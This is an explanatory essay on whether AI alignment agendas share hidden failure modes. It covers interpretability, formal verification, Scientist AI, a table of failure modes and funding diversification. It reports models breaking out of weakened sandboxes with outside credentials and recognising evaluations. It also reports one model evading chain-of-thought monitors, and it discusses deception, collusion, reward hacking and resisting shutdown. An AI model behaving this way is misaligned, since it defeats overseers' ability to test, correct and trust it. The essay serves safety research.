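# Hidden dependence among AI alignment research agendas

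## What are the main alignment agendas, and what would make them independent?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. Researchers pursue several lines of work on it, called agendas, each with its own methods and its own account of how it would make AI safe. People often describe the agendas as separate bets, so if the usual way of training and testing models fails, one of the others may still succeed. This is less reassuring if the agendas can all fail for the same reason.

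In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the difficulty in two. Outer alignment, as he uses the term, is the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Developers can notice and correct a model's mistakes as long as people can read a record of what it did and judge it, but not once the work is too advanced for them to understand. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to behave well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. A model that does what its trainers want only so that training won't change it has failed at inner alignment, even if its behavior looks good.

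The large developers mostly rely on what researchers often call "prosaic" alignment, or mainstream methods. Engineers first pretrain a neural network, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across a vast body of human writing. They then shape it with feedback: people or other models rate its answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, pushes the network towards well-rated answers and completed tasks. Last comes behavioral testing, in which testers judge the model by what it outputs and does on inputs they have chosen. (Another name for this is black-box testing, since nobody looks inside.)

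These methods have worked better than many people feared. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives two reasons. Pretraining on human writing gave models some grasp of human values that developers didn't have to teach from scratch, and models have improved in small enough steps for developers to learn from their mistakes. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects much to break once they are. The case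 for other agendas depends on how current methods perform on superhuman models, which nobody has yet been able to test.

### How developers test models in late 2026

In December 2026 OpenAI described three kinds of test in *How we measure alignment* (2026). Engineers run fixed tests on each new model, monitor models during training and internal use, and use AI agents as auditors to look for misbehavior. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the post, the fixed tests check among other things whether an agent gets round restrictions, misleads users, acts without permission or conceals an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task. Some of these tests appear under headings such as "Obeying Restrictions" and "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Because the tests stay the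 same, engineers can compare generations of models and see whether a repair worked, but they learn only about risks they already had in mind. The auditors can find new problems, but what they find depends on their access and resources, and a problem they provoke may be common or very rare in ordinary use.

Anthropic's tests of its Mythos 5.2 model are an example of such results and show why they are hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Across all its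 testing, Anthropic also found that the new model voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model except its sibling Fable 5.2, which the company says makes real-world behavior harder to predict. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test, stated or not, evaluation awareness. The escape rate alone cannot show whether the drop came entirely from Anthropic fixing the fault or partly from the model recognizing the trap more often.

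OpenAI has the same problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review of OpenAI's safety report on those two models, repeats the report's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he treats an unchanged score as a decline. However, evaluation awareness does not always make a model look better in tests. RBC-Ukraine reports a study in which OpenAI found that models more prone to "metagaming", reasoning about how they will be scored, followed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. In either case, the test score is a poor guide to how a model behaves outside the test.

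Outside assessors are now examining some of this. According to OpenAI's November 2026 post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside the company. Transluce will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured), according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo will look for evidence that models work covertly against their developers, and Goodfire will analyze the models' internals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Additional assessors will help with careless tests and wishful reading of results, but will help less with a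 model that behaves differently whenever it detects a test, whoever runs it.

### Four alternatives

Interpretability, also called white-box work, means reading or changing a model's internal computations to learn why it behaves as it does. It works with activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement from a research conference, says the work might uncover hidden flaws and, if the understanding is thorough enough, support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Hubinger gives a reason to expect interpretability to remain useful longer than behavioral testing. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly in a test, he argues, but it is not clear that it can get better at not thinking about the act while it performs. This argument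 identifies no obvious obstacle to interpretability as models improve, but it leaves open whether researchers can read such thoughts at all. The Singapore statement still treats tools that find flaws better than black-box methods as a research frontier, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, pays particular attention to whether the same tasks can be done equally well without interpretability.

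Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Supporters value it because a proof covers every case the assumptions allow, while a test covers only the cases someone tried. The more ambitious versions would extend the proof to what an AI does in the world. This requires a world model, which is a written or learned description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. Supporters think this approach could survive the failure of mainstream methods because the proof does not depend on the AI being trustworthy. An untrusted model can propose a plan with a proof that a simple program checks. Current practice is far more limited. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies that apply formal methods to the plans of agents built on language models, finds only one approach in demonstrated commercial use,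 runtime monitoring. In this approach, software checks actions against a formal rule as the agent runs, and the guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead.

Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of goal-directed reasoning and action, which researchers hope to use to define a safe agent. They ask, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and what it would mean for an agent to accept correction without trying to prevent it. They want definitions and theorems that hold for any sufficiently capable agent, however it was produced, so supporters expect the work to remain useful after today's training methods are replaced. The work is more urgent if Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is right to expect a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's capabilities suddenly carry over to many new domains while its alignment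 does not. He argues that most current proposals neglect this problem. Garriga-Alonso takes nearly the opposite view, that progress so far has been extremely smooth, so developers can fail many times and still learn. If progress stays smooth, the theory is much less urgent.

Non-agentic AI is a system built to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The best-known proposal is "Scientist AI", from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. Its supporters hope to get much of the scientific value of advanced AI without creating an agent, and to use the system to judge whether an agent's proposed action is dangerous. The failures people fear most from mainstream methods come from agents. Hubinger worries most about long-horizon reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks such as running a company, where acquiring money and influence helps and the model has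 reason to hide its aims. A system without aims would not have that reason. He also thinks that training on prediction alone produces a predictor rather than an agent, and that this has so far held up through large increases in scale. He has lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone leads to catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%. These are one researcher's judgements about ordinary language models, not about Bengio's design.

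### Four ways to depend on another agenda

One agenda depends on another when researchers can trust or use its results only if the other's methods or assumptions hold. When agendas are treated as a set of bets, two of them are independent if learning that one has failed doesn't change the other's estimated chance of success. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, 2025) compares alignment techniques by the failure modes they share, where a failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety. Agendas with very different methods can still depend on each other in at least four ways.

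The most direct kind of dependence is in checking results. Suppose an interpretability tool indicates that a model has a hidden goal. The easiest way to verify this is to watch whether the model behaves as though it had that goal. Much of the applied work relies on this kind of feedback. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of research agendas, describes "pragmatic interpretability" researchers as using lightweight tools and getting feedback from proxy tasks, which stand in for the real safety problem. If behavior on those tasks is misleading, researchers will keep the wrong tools. As a partial solution, Hubinger recommends deliberately training a fault into a model, so that the right answer is known beforehand, and seeing whether the tool finds it. Researchers call such a model a model organism. This check no longer relies on catching the model misbehaving, but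 it does rely on planted faults resembling the ones that training produces by accident. Full independence would require a way to confirm a tool's findings without using the model's behavior at all.

An agenda can also depend on another by needing a trusted part that only the other can supply. In formal verification, for example, a proof can show that a system meets the requirement as written, but not that the requirement is the right one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that automatic translation of ordinary language into formal statements produces well-formed statements that often fail to capture the meaning, so a correct proof can give false assurance. When a language model does the translating, the proof is only as reliable as that model's understanding and honesty, both of which come from mainstream methods. Other parts of a safety proof have the same problem. An engineer can remove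 the dependence by writing the requirement by hand, which is practical for "never send money without approval" but much less so for "do no harm".

Third, some agendas can be built only with another agenda's training methods. The only known way to make a broadly capable predictor of the world is to train a large neural network, so a non-agentic system would very likely begin the same way a chatbot does. Its safety would then depend in part on the claim that training for prediction does not produce agents. Hubinger believes this claim but says it might fail at some point. The people who run such training also do not fully foresee its results. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls the company's large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. Agent foundations avoids this dependence while it remains theory, but may acquire it when someone tries to build the agent the theory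 describes. An agenda with its own way of producing capable systems would be free of this dependence, but none of the four has shown one.

Fourth, two agendas can be dependent even if they share no tool, part or training method, because they may owe their reputations to the same few people. If one group of funders and reviewers judged both promising, any blind spot in that group's judgement affects both estimates. Agreement among people who were trained together and read the same arguments is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The remedy is to get a second opinion from people who could plausibly have disagreed.

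Techniques that look different can also share assumptions. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives the same list of assumptions, word for word, for steering, which alters a model's internal representations while it runs, and for inoculation prompting, which invites mild misbehavior during training to keep it from spreading into worse behavior. The list includes the assumptions that models do not form inner optimizers (learned subsystems with goals of their own), will not easily deceive without practice, and learn roughly human concepts. The wording comes from the review rather than from the researchers who develop the techniques, and the match may reflect how the review groups its entries as much as the techniques themselves. If the list is accurate for both, a single discovery, such as a model that deceives well at its first attempt, would count against both techniques.

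Safety arguments within one company can share a weak point in the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four separate reasons to think that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the particular training the current models received, and an assessment of the models themselves. One limitation the company lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. That would directly weaken the assessment, and it would also weaken the evidence from earlier models to the extent that this evidence comes from watching how they behaved.

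### What a shared assumption costs

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose five agendas each have a 20% chance of success, and one success is enough. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%.

Now suppose that all five agendas need the same assumption, for instance that developers would notice if a model were deceiving them, and that this assumption is 40% likely to be true. If it is true, each agenda independently has a 50% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 20% chance overall (0.4 × 0.5), so looking at their individual chances would not reveal the dependence. But the chance that at least one succeeds is much lower than it would be if the agendas were independent. Even if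 the assumption is true, there is a 3% chance (0.5⁵) that all five fail, so the chance of at least one success is 0.4 × 0.97, or 39%.

Adding more agendas that rely on the same assumption barely helps. A sixth raises the total chance of success from 38.75% to 39.4%, a gain of 0.6 points, and no number of further ones could raise it above 40%. An agenda that does not need the assumption would add 6 points even with only a 10% chance of success, because it would succeed in a tenth of the 61% of cases where all the others fail. On these numbers, a funder who ranked proposals by their individual chance of success would choose the sixth agenda that shares the assumption and get about a tenth of the benefit.

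The shared assumption reduces the value of a fallback even more. If four independent agendas have failed, the fifth still has a 20% chance of success. If all five depend on the shared assumption, four failures are strong evidence that it is false, and the fifth agenda's chance drops to 2%.

All this assumes that the shared assumption is strictly necessary. Suppose instead that it only helps, so that each agenda succeeds 35% of the time when it holds and 10% of the time when it does not. Each agenda's overall chance is again 20%, but the chance of at least one success is 60%, not far below the independent figure. So when two agendas turn out to share an assumption, the next question is whether either could still work without it.

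The same arithmetic applies if the five agendas have nothing in common except that the same reviewers rated them all. The 40% is then the chance that those reviewers know how to recognize a promising agenda.

The calculation also assumes that one successful agenda would be enough, as talk of separate bets implies. If safety required two particular agendas to succeed together, the shared assumption would raise the odds. For example, a proof might have a requirement that only interpretability could confirm. Both agendas would then succeed 10% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent.

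## How many ways of failing do alignment techniques share, and does it matter?

The harm a shared assumption can do depends on how much the agendas share. The most direct attempt to measure that overlap is *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, in which Leonard Dung and Florian Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes. They released a preprint in October 2025 and published the paper in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

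They start from defense in depth, which means stacking several protections so that safety survives when some of them fail. Nuclear plants, for example, back up a reliable reactor with surveillance and emergency plans. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case out of ten billion if they were independent, but in one case out of ten if they always failed together. Google DeepMind (in its plans against misuse) and OpenAI both appeal to defense in depth, so it matters which case is closer to the truth.

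### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai consider only techniques meant to make a system safe through its training or design. They leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, though they think these are promising because they work so differently.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on people's ratings, uses a second network, called a reward model, that learns to predict those ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI evaluator makes judgements based on principles written by people. Weak-to-strong training trains a more capable model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect answers, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge and training rewards the winner, on the assumption that the truth is easier to argue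 for than a falsehood. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into pieces that weaker AIs can do, training then teaches those AIs the combined skill, and the cycle repeats. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's activations that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI is a non-agentic design from Bengio and his colleagues.

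The failure modes are meant to be general enough to affect techniques that have little in common technically. (Debate also fails if falsehoods are as easy to argue for as truths, but Dung and Mai leave this out because it affects only debate.) The first is that the "safety tax", usually a loss of performance, may be more than developers will accept. For example, nobody would agree to build only AI at the level of 2010, however safe it was. The second is capability growth that is extreme or comes in sudden jumps. The third is deception that starts early in training, so that a model pretends to be aligned while its developers can still change it. The fourth is collusion, in which AI systems cooperate to undermine the people or systems overseeing them. The fifth is emergent misalignment, a recent finding. Researchers trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models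 then behaved badly in many unrelated areas. The sixth is that judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. The seventh is that a model generalizes dangerously, for instance by learning to behave well only in situations that resemble its training.

In the table below, "yes" means that Dung and Mai mark the technique as vulnerable.

| Technique | High cost | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Dangerous generalization |
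|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

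The techniques that learn from feedback have nearly the same failure modes. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are rated the same on every failure mode, and RLHF differs only in avoiding collusion, because its feedback comes from people. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the fact that all three use pretraining followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Debate has much the same failure modes, except that a debater might expose an opponent's deception. Dangerous generalization threatens six of the seven techniques, more than any other failure mode does.

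Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes, but both have practical drawbacks. Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would tempt decision makers to use something else. Iterated amplification needs a person to break up every task, and Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained that way.

The pattern is more worrying because, apart from representation engineering, the techniques that developers can easily combine are the ones that fail together. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and interpretability fit easily into the way companies already train models. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its skills and its alignment in a single process, and Scientist AI needs a new architecture, so these might work better as replacements than as extra layers. Dung and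 Mai see value in keeping a replacement ready, such as a type of agent designed not to resist shutdown, in case current models start to resist it.

### How much weight the table can bear

Dung and Mai filled in each cell by reasoning, sometimes from other people's results, and ran no experiments of their own. They describe the analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain".

The table sometimes contradicts their reasoning, in both the preprint and the published version. They mark iterated amplification as safe from early deception and collusion, but write in the text that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. They mark capability growth as unclear for Scientist AI, but conclude in the text that it is a failure mode, because agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system and because even a chatbot without goals could manipulate people. Going by the text, Scientist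 AI has two failure modes instead of one, and iterated amplification has four instead of two. Iterated amplification would then look only slightly better than RLHF, which has five.

Their discussion of representation engineering has a similar slip. They describe it as prone to deception but not to debate's other weaknesses, which include dangerous generalization, although both their table and their earlier reasoning count dangerous generalization against it. This matters because they recommend combining representation engineering with debate on the grounds that each covers the other's weaknesses. According to their own table, the pair would still be vulnerable to dangerous generalization. And if debate turns out to be too expensive, adding a cheap technique to it will not help.

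Even a consistent table would not show how strongly failures are correlated, because a "yes" can mean anything from a small chance of failure to near certainty. Suppose two techniques are vulnerable to the same condition, and it arises. If each then has a 10% chance of failing, and their failures are otherwise independent, both fail 1% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, both fail 81% of the time. The table also doesn't estimate how likely each condition is.

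Some of the apparent overlap comes from how Dung and Mai defined the columns. The capability growth column combines very high capability with sudden jumps, and their reasons for marking it differ by technique. RLHF fails when a model becomes too advanced for people to judge, however gradually it gets there. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training fail when a new model is too far ahead of the previous one for the older model to supervise it. Steady progress to superhuman ability would therefore break RLHF but might leave the other two working. Debate also fails at some level of ability, but at a higher one than RLHF does, because the judge only has to follow the argument.

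The definition of dangerous generalization covers only generalization from alignment training. Scientist AI is the only exception in that column because its design does not rely on such training. But Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as vulnerable because neural networks may generalize in dangerous and unexpected ways. Scientist AI would also be a neural network, so the case for exempting it is weaker than it looks.

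The table may also understate overlap, since an evaluator with the same blind spots as the model it is judging will miss the same problems even if the two don't collude. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build, defend and attack software, describes some evidence of shared errors. In a study by Nogueira and colleagues covering 224 programming problems and twelve models, programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the gain in reliability that independence would have allowed. The paper also cites findings that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself. Nogueira's study is a preprint still awaiting peer review, and a bug is not the same as a misaligned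 goal, but the results are a reason to doubt RLAIF's assumption that one model can independently check another.

Researchers could replace some of the guesses with measurements. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports tests on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in its raw pretrained form and in a version tuned with RLHF to follow instructions. The researchers planted faults in the models and then applied five kinds of consistency training, which teaches a model to give answers that agree with one another. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, rose by 19.8% in the raw model but barely changed in the tuned one. Reward hacking fell by about 15% in both versions, and two other planted faults changed little. So earlier RLHF protected the model against one side effect of consistency training but had little influence on the others. A table that rates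 techniques one at a time cannot capture this interaction. But nobody can yet run such an experiment on a superhuman model, and planted faults may not behave like ones that arise by accident.

The table's biggest limitation is that it omits some techniques and ways of failing. Its only example of interpretability is representation engineering, which is unusual because it changes the model as well as reading it. Dung and Mai worry that it could train a model to deceive more effectively, a danger that mostly arises when researchers train against what they find. A tool that only reads activations might avoid that problem, although researchers would still need a way to check its readings. The paper opens with an example of how representation engineering could fail, in which the behavior that matters doesn't correspond to any stable pattern inside the model. None of the table's seven columns covers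 this failure, so the low count for representation engineering is partly due to the choice of columns.

Formal verification and agent foundations have no rows. Dung and Mai note that the safety of neural networks is difficult to prove mathematically, and they analyze only one design that aims at principled guarantees, Scientist AI. They add in a footnote that even a provably safe system could fail, because the formal definition of safety might be too narrow or the system might perform too poorly for anyone to use. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more broadly that verification, runtime guardrails and alignment training each leave important failure modes open. For proofs, it treats a sufficiently accurate world model as a strong assumption. A row for formal verification would therefore need at least one new column, for proofs that are correct but rest on a false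 description of the world. Agent foundations would be harder to add, because it doesn't yet offer a technique to rate. Of the four alternatives to mainstream methods, Dung and Mai cover one kind of interpretability and one non-agentic design, and they don't examine what those two need from mainstream methods in order to work.

### Should researchers favor techniques that fail differently?

Dung and Mai think research on a technique with unusual failure modes should often take priority over research on a more reliable one that tends to fail when the others do. They suggest that governments fund Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because private companies, fearing they would fall behind, are unlikely to accept the cost. They find Scientist AI the more tractable of the two because it does not depend on human annotation and has no obvious performance ceiling. They would like the leading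 AI companies to study whether debate can work within ordinary training, with representation engineering added, and they see generalization from alignment training as one of the field's most pressing problems. They also conclude that if failures are highly correlated, a catastrophe is more likely than it seems, and companies should develop and deploy dangerous systems more cautiously.

Krakovna (2017) made an earlier version of this argument in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, proposing that research teams should work from different assumptions because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. She asked, for instance, whether future systems would resemble current ones, whether researchers should define a concept such as harm directly or have the system learn it from feedback, and whether an AI would be one unified agent or many separate modules. She thought modular systems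 and less popular kinds of agent were relatively neglected, and she considered the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial work useful because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. Because she compares the assumptions behind research rather than the ways a finished technique might fail, agent foundations can count as useful by her standard, although it has no place in Dung and Mai's table. She also advised grantmakers to keep bringing in people with different backgrounds, and suggested a possible lottery among proposals that pass a quality check.

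Some funders now reason in a similar way. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) created the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million, and says it deliberately chose research areas it thinks the safety community underrates. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to it, partly to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading companies.

Critics reply that the comparison with an investment portfolio is mistaken. Investors diversify because they will accept a somewhat lower return for less variance. According to the critics, people trying to prevent a catastrophe have no reason to care about variance and should put their effort wherever it reduces the risk most. *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the investor's reasoning with an imaginary stock. Each year it has a 95% chance of growing tenfold and a 5% chance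 of becoming worthless. Its expected return is enormous, but someone who keeps all their money in it has less than a 1% chance of having anything left after a century. One reader objected that charitable work mostly doesn't compound like this, because the benefits go to the people it helps and not back into the fund, so a donor should choose the highest expected value.

There are also practical reasons to concentrate on fewer agendas. Research is very hard to do alone in a field, so the first few people to join may each add more than the one before. If alignment work reduces risk only once it is mature, several half-finished agendas could be worth less than a single finished one, and the best choice would be the agenda that suits the kind of AI that companies are most likely to build. A researcher who is much better at interpretability than at anything else would also contribute much less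 after switching to agent foundations for the sake of balance.

The critics are right about variance, but overlap still matters to someone who cares only about expected value, because another agenda helps only if it succeeds where the others fail. Both sides want to maximize the same thing, and much of their disagreement is about how much extra effort would help.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder can put everything into agenda A for a 30% chance of success, or split the money between A and B. If returns are diminishing, half the money might still give A a 20% chance and B a 15% chance. The split then gives a 32% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.8 × 0.85) if they are independent. If B can succeed only when A does, the split gives just a 20% chance, and the funder should back A alone. But if returns are increasing, half the money might give each agenda only a 5% chance,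 and the split then gives less than a 10% chance even if they are independent. Diversification is worthwhile when further spending on the leading agenda achieves little and the alternative fails for different reasons.

On this reasoning, the case for diversifying is strongest when the alternative is adding money and people to work that large companies already do. These companies pay for RLHF because it makes their products more useful, so an outside funder probably adds little there. The critics' point about increasing returns applies more to very small agendas, so a funder should probably support a few of them properly instead of giving each a token grant. Talent for one agenda is a good reason for an established researcher to stay with it, but it limits a funder less, because a funder can recruit newcomers, as Krakovna recommends. If all researchers follow the same judgement about which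 agenda is best, they will crowd into it until returns diminish.

Concentrating on the most likely path also requires knowing which path that is. Many early AI safety researchers chose reinforcement learning because it seemed the most promising route to general AI, and relatively few worked on the deep learning methods behind today's language models. Someone confident that advanced AI will come from scaling up current models has good reason to concentrate on methods that work with them, while someone less confident has reason to keep other agendas alive even if their current prospects are worse. Another reply to *Uncorrelated Bets* makes a similar point: an option that gets no money may disappear before anyone learns it was better, and neglecting it may discourage others from starting anything like it.

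An agenda that nobody adopts adds no protection, however differently it fails. Scientist AI has the fewest failure modes in Dung and Mai's table, but its one clear failure mode is cost, which could prevent its use altogether. Its value as a fallback depends on whether developers would notice that mainstream methods had failed and still have time and reason to switch. If a model successfully hid its aims, they might never notice, so Scientist AI would have to be in use already to help.

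Adding agendas can also do harm. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) argues that researchers use "alignment" for several different goals, and that a realistic intervention can promote one of them while working against another. It attributes these conflicts partly to different ideas of what the threat is. A funder who diversifies should therefore check whether a new agenda would make an existing one less likely to succeed, as well as whether the two would fail together.

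## How do researchers check that an interpretability tool is right?

A tool that reads a model's activations can back up behavioral testing only if people can tell whether its readings are true. Nobody can see a hidden goal by looking at the raw numbers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that the true causes of a model's behavior are usually unknown, so they score an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do after its prompt is edited. Most other checks also rely on the model's behavior, though each does so at a different step.

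### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers gather labelled examples, such as true and false statements, record the activations each one produces, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then test it on examples they held back. The score measures agreement with the labels, so it cannot show that a probe is more accurate than its labels.

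Some labels, such as "this sentence mentions France," don't depend on the model's behavior, and anyone can check them by reading the sentence. But a label such as "the model is lying" describes the model, so someone has to assign it by looking at what the model wrote or did. The probes that matter most for alignment need labels based on the model's behavior.

Even a perfect score shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change or remove an internal component and check whether the output changes. If a model stops refusing dangerous requests when they remove a component, that component is involved in refusal. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it comes entirely from the output. For refusals this hardly matters, because a refusal is easy to recognize. But if researchers suppress a supposed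 deception component and the answers start to look honest, they still have to work out whether the answers are honest.

### One network, many explanations

Interventions can also confirm several explanations that contradict one another. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check the candidate explanations one by one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". An explanation should identify which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

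One common approach starts by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same answers as the whole when it runs alone. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with an error of zero. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to read its neurons as logical steps consistent with the activations.

The other approach starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that might carry out its steps. To test a match, researchers intervene on both, changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network, then compare the outputs. In a network with six hidden neurons, they tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed perfectly. Each algorithm had some of these matches, so two incompatible accounts of the same network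 passed a strict intervention test.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. A language model has to use its neurons for far more tasks than these toy networks do, which might rule out many of the alternatives. But as Méloux and colleagues say, anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

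They also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation only has to predict and control what the network does. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics without harm, though the two posit different underlying entities and make the same predictions. The reply works if competing explanations agree wherever people will rely on them. Researchers can check this for XOR, which has only four possible inputs. But a language model can receive practically unlimited inputs, so two explanations that agree on every tested prompt may disagree on one that triggers a dangerous action.

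### Sparse autoencoders and reconstruction

Many concepts overlap in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate them. It learns a dictionary of features, often tens of thousands, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features. Researchers hope each feature matches one concept the model uses.

Researchers may check whether a single feature predicts a concept such as positive sentiment, which requires labels. They may also edit the features and watch the output. For example, they replace some of the feature values for a statement about Paris with those for Tokyo, then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. In a third test, one language model writes a description of a feature and another uses it to predict which texts will activate the feature. This test relies on other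 language models, which mainstream methods produced, but doesn't use the studied model's output.

In a reconstruction check, researchers rebuild the activations from the features and measure how close the result is to the original. The check doesn't use the model's behavior or anyone's judgement about concepts. The usual score is explained variance. To calculate it, researchers divide the average squared error by the average squared error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1, so a perfect copy scores 1.

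Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders both numbers. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

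An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations accurately with the wrong features, because different sets of features can add up to the same total. Rare features also add little to the total error, so an autoencoder can miss them and still score well. This is a serious weakness if the feature of interest is a plan that the model rarely considers. Even if the features are right, accurate reconstruction doesn't show that researchers have named them correctly.

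Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They set some parts of their autoencoders at random and, during training, either kept those parts fixed or limited how far they could move. If the usual tests can identify real features, these autoencoders should have scored much worse than ordinary ones. But they scored 0.87 on descriptions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on predicting concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing. So the tests that use behavior did not reveal the problem either.

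The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because in the version that did best, the features could turn up to about 37 degrees from their random starting directions and so could still learn something. When the directions could not move at all, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder, and editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another. The tests can therefore distinguish a trained autoencoder from one with completely random directions, but not reliably from one that has learned only a little. The researchers present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders.

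### The trouble with labelling deception

A reliable tool would help most with detecting deception, but that is also where labeled examples are hardest to get. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector requires examples known to be deceptive in this sense and others known to be honest. The researchers argue that the field does not yet have such examples.

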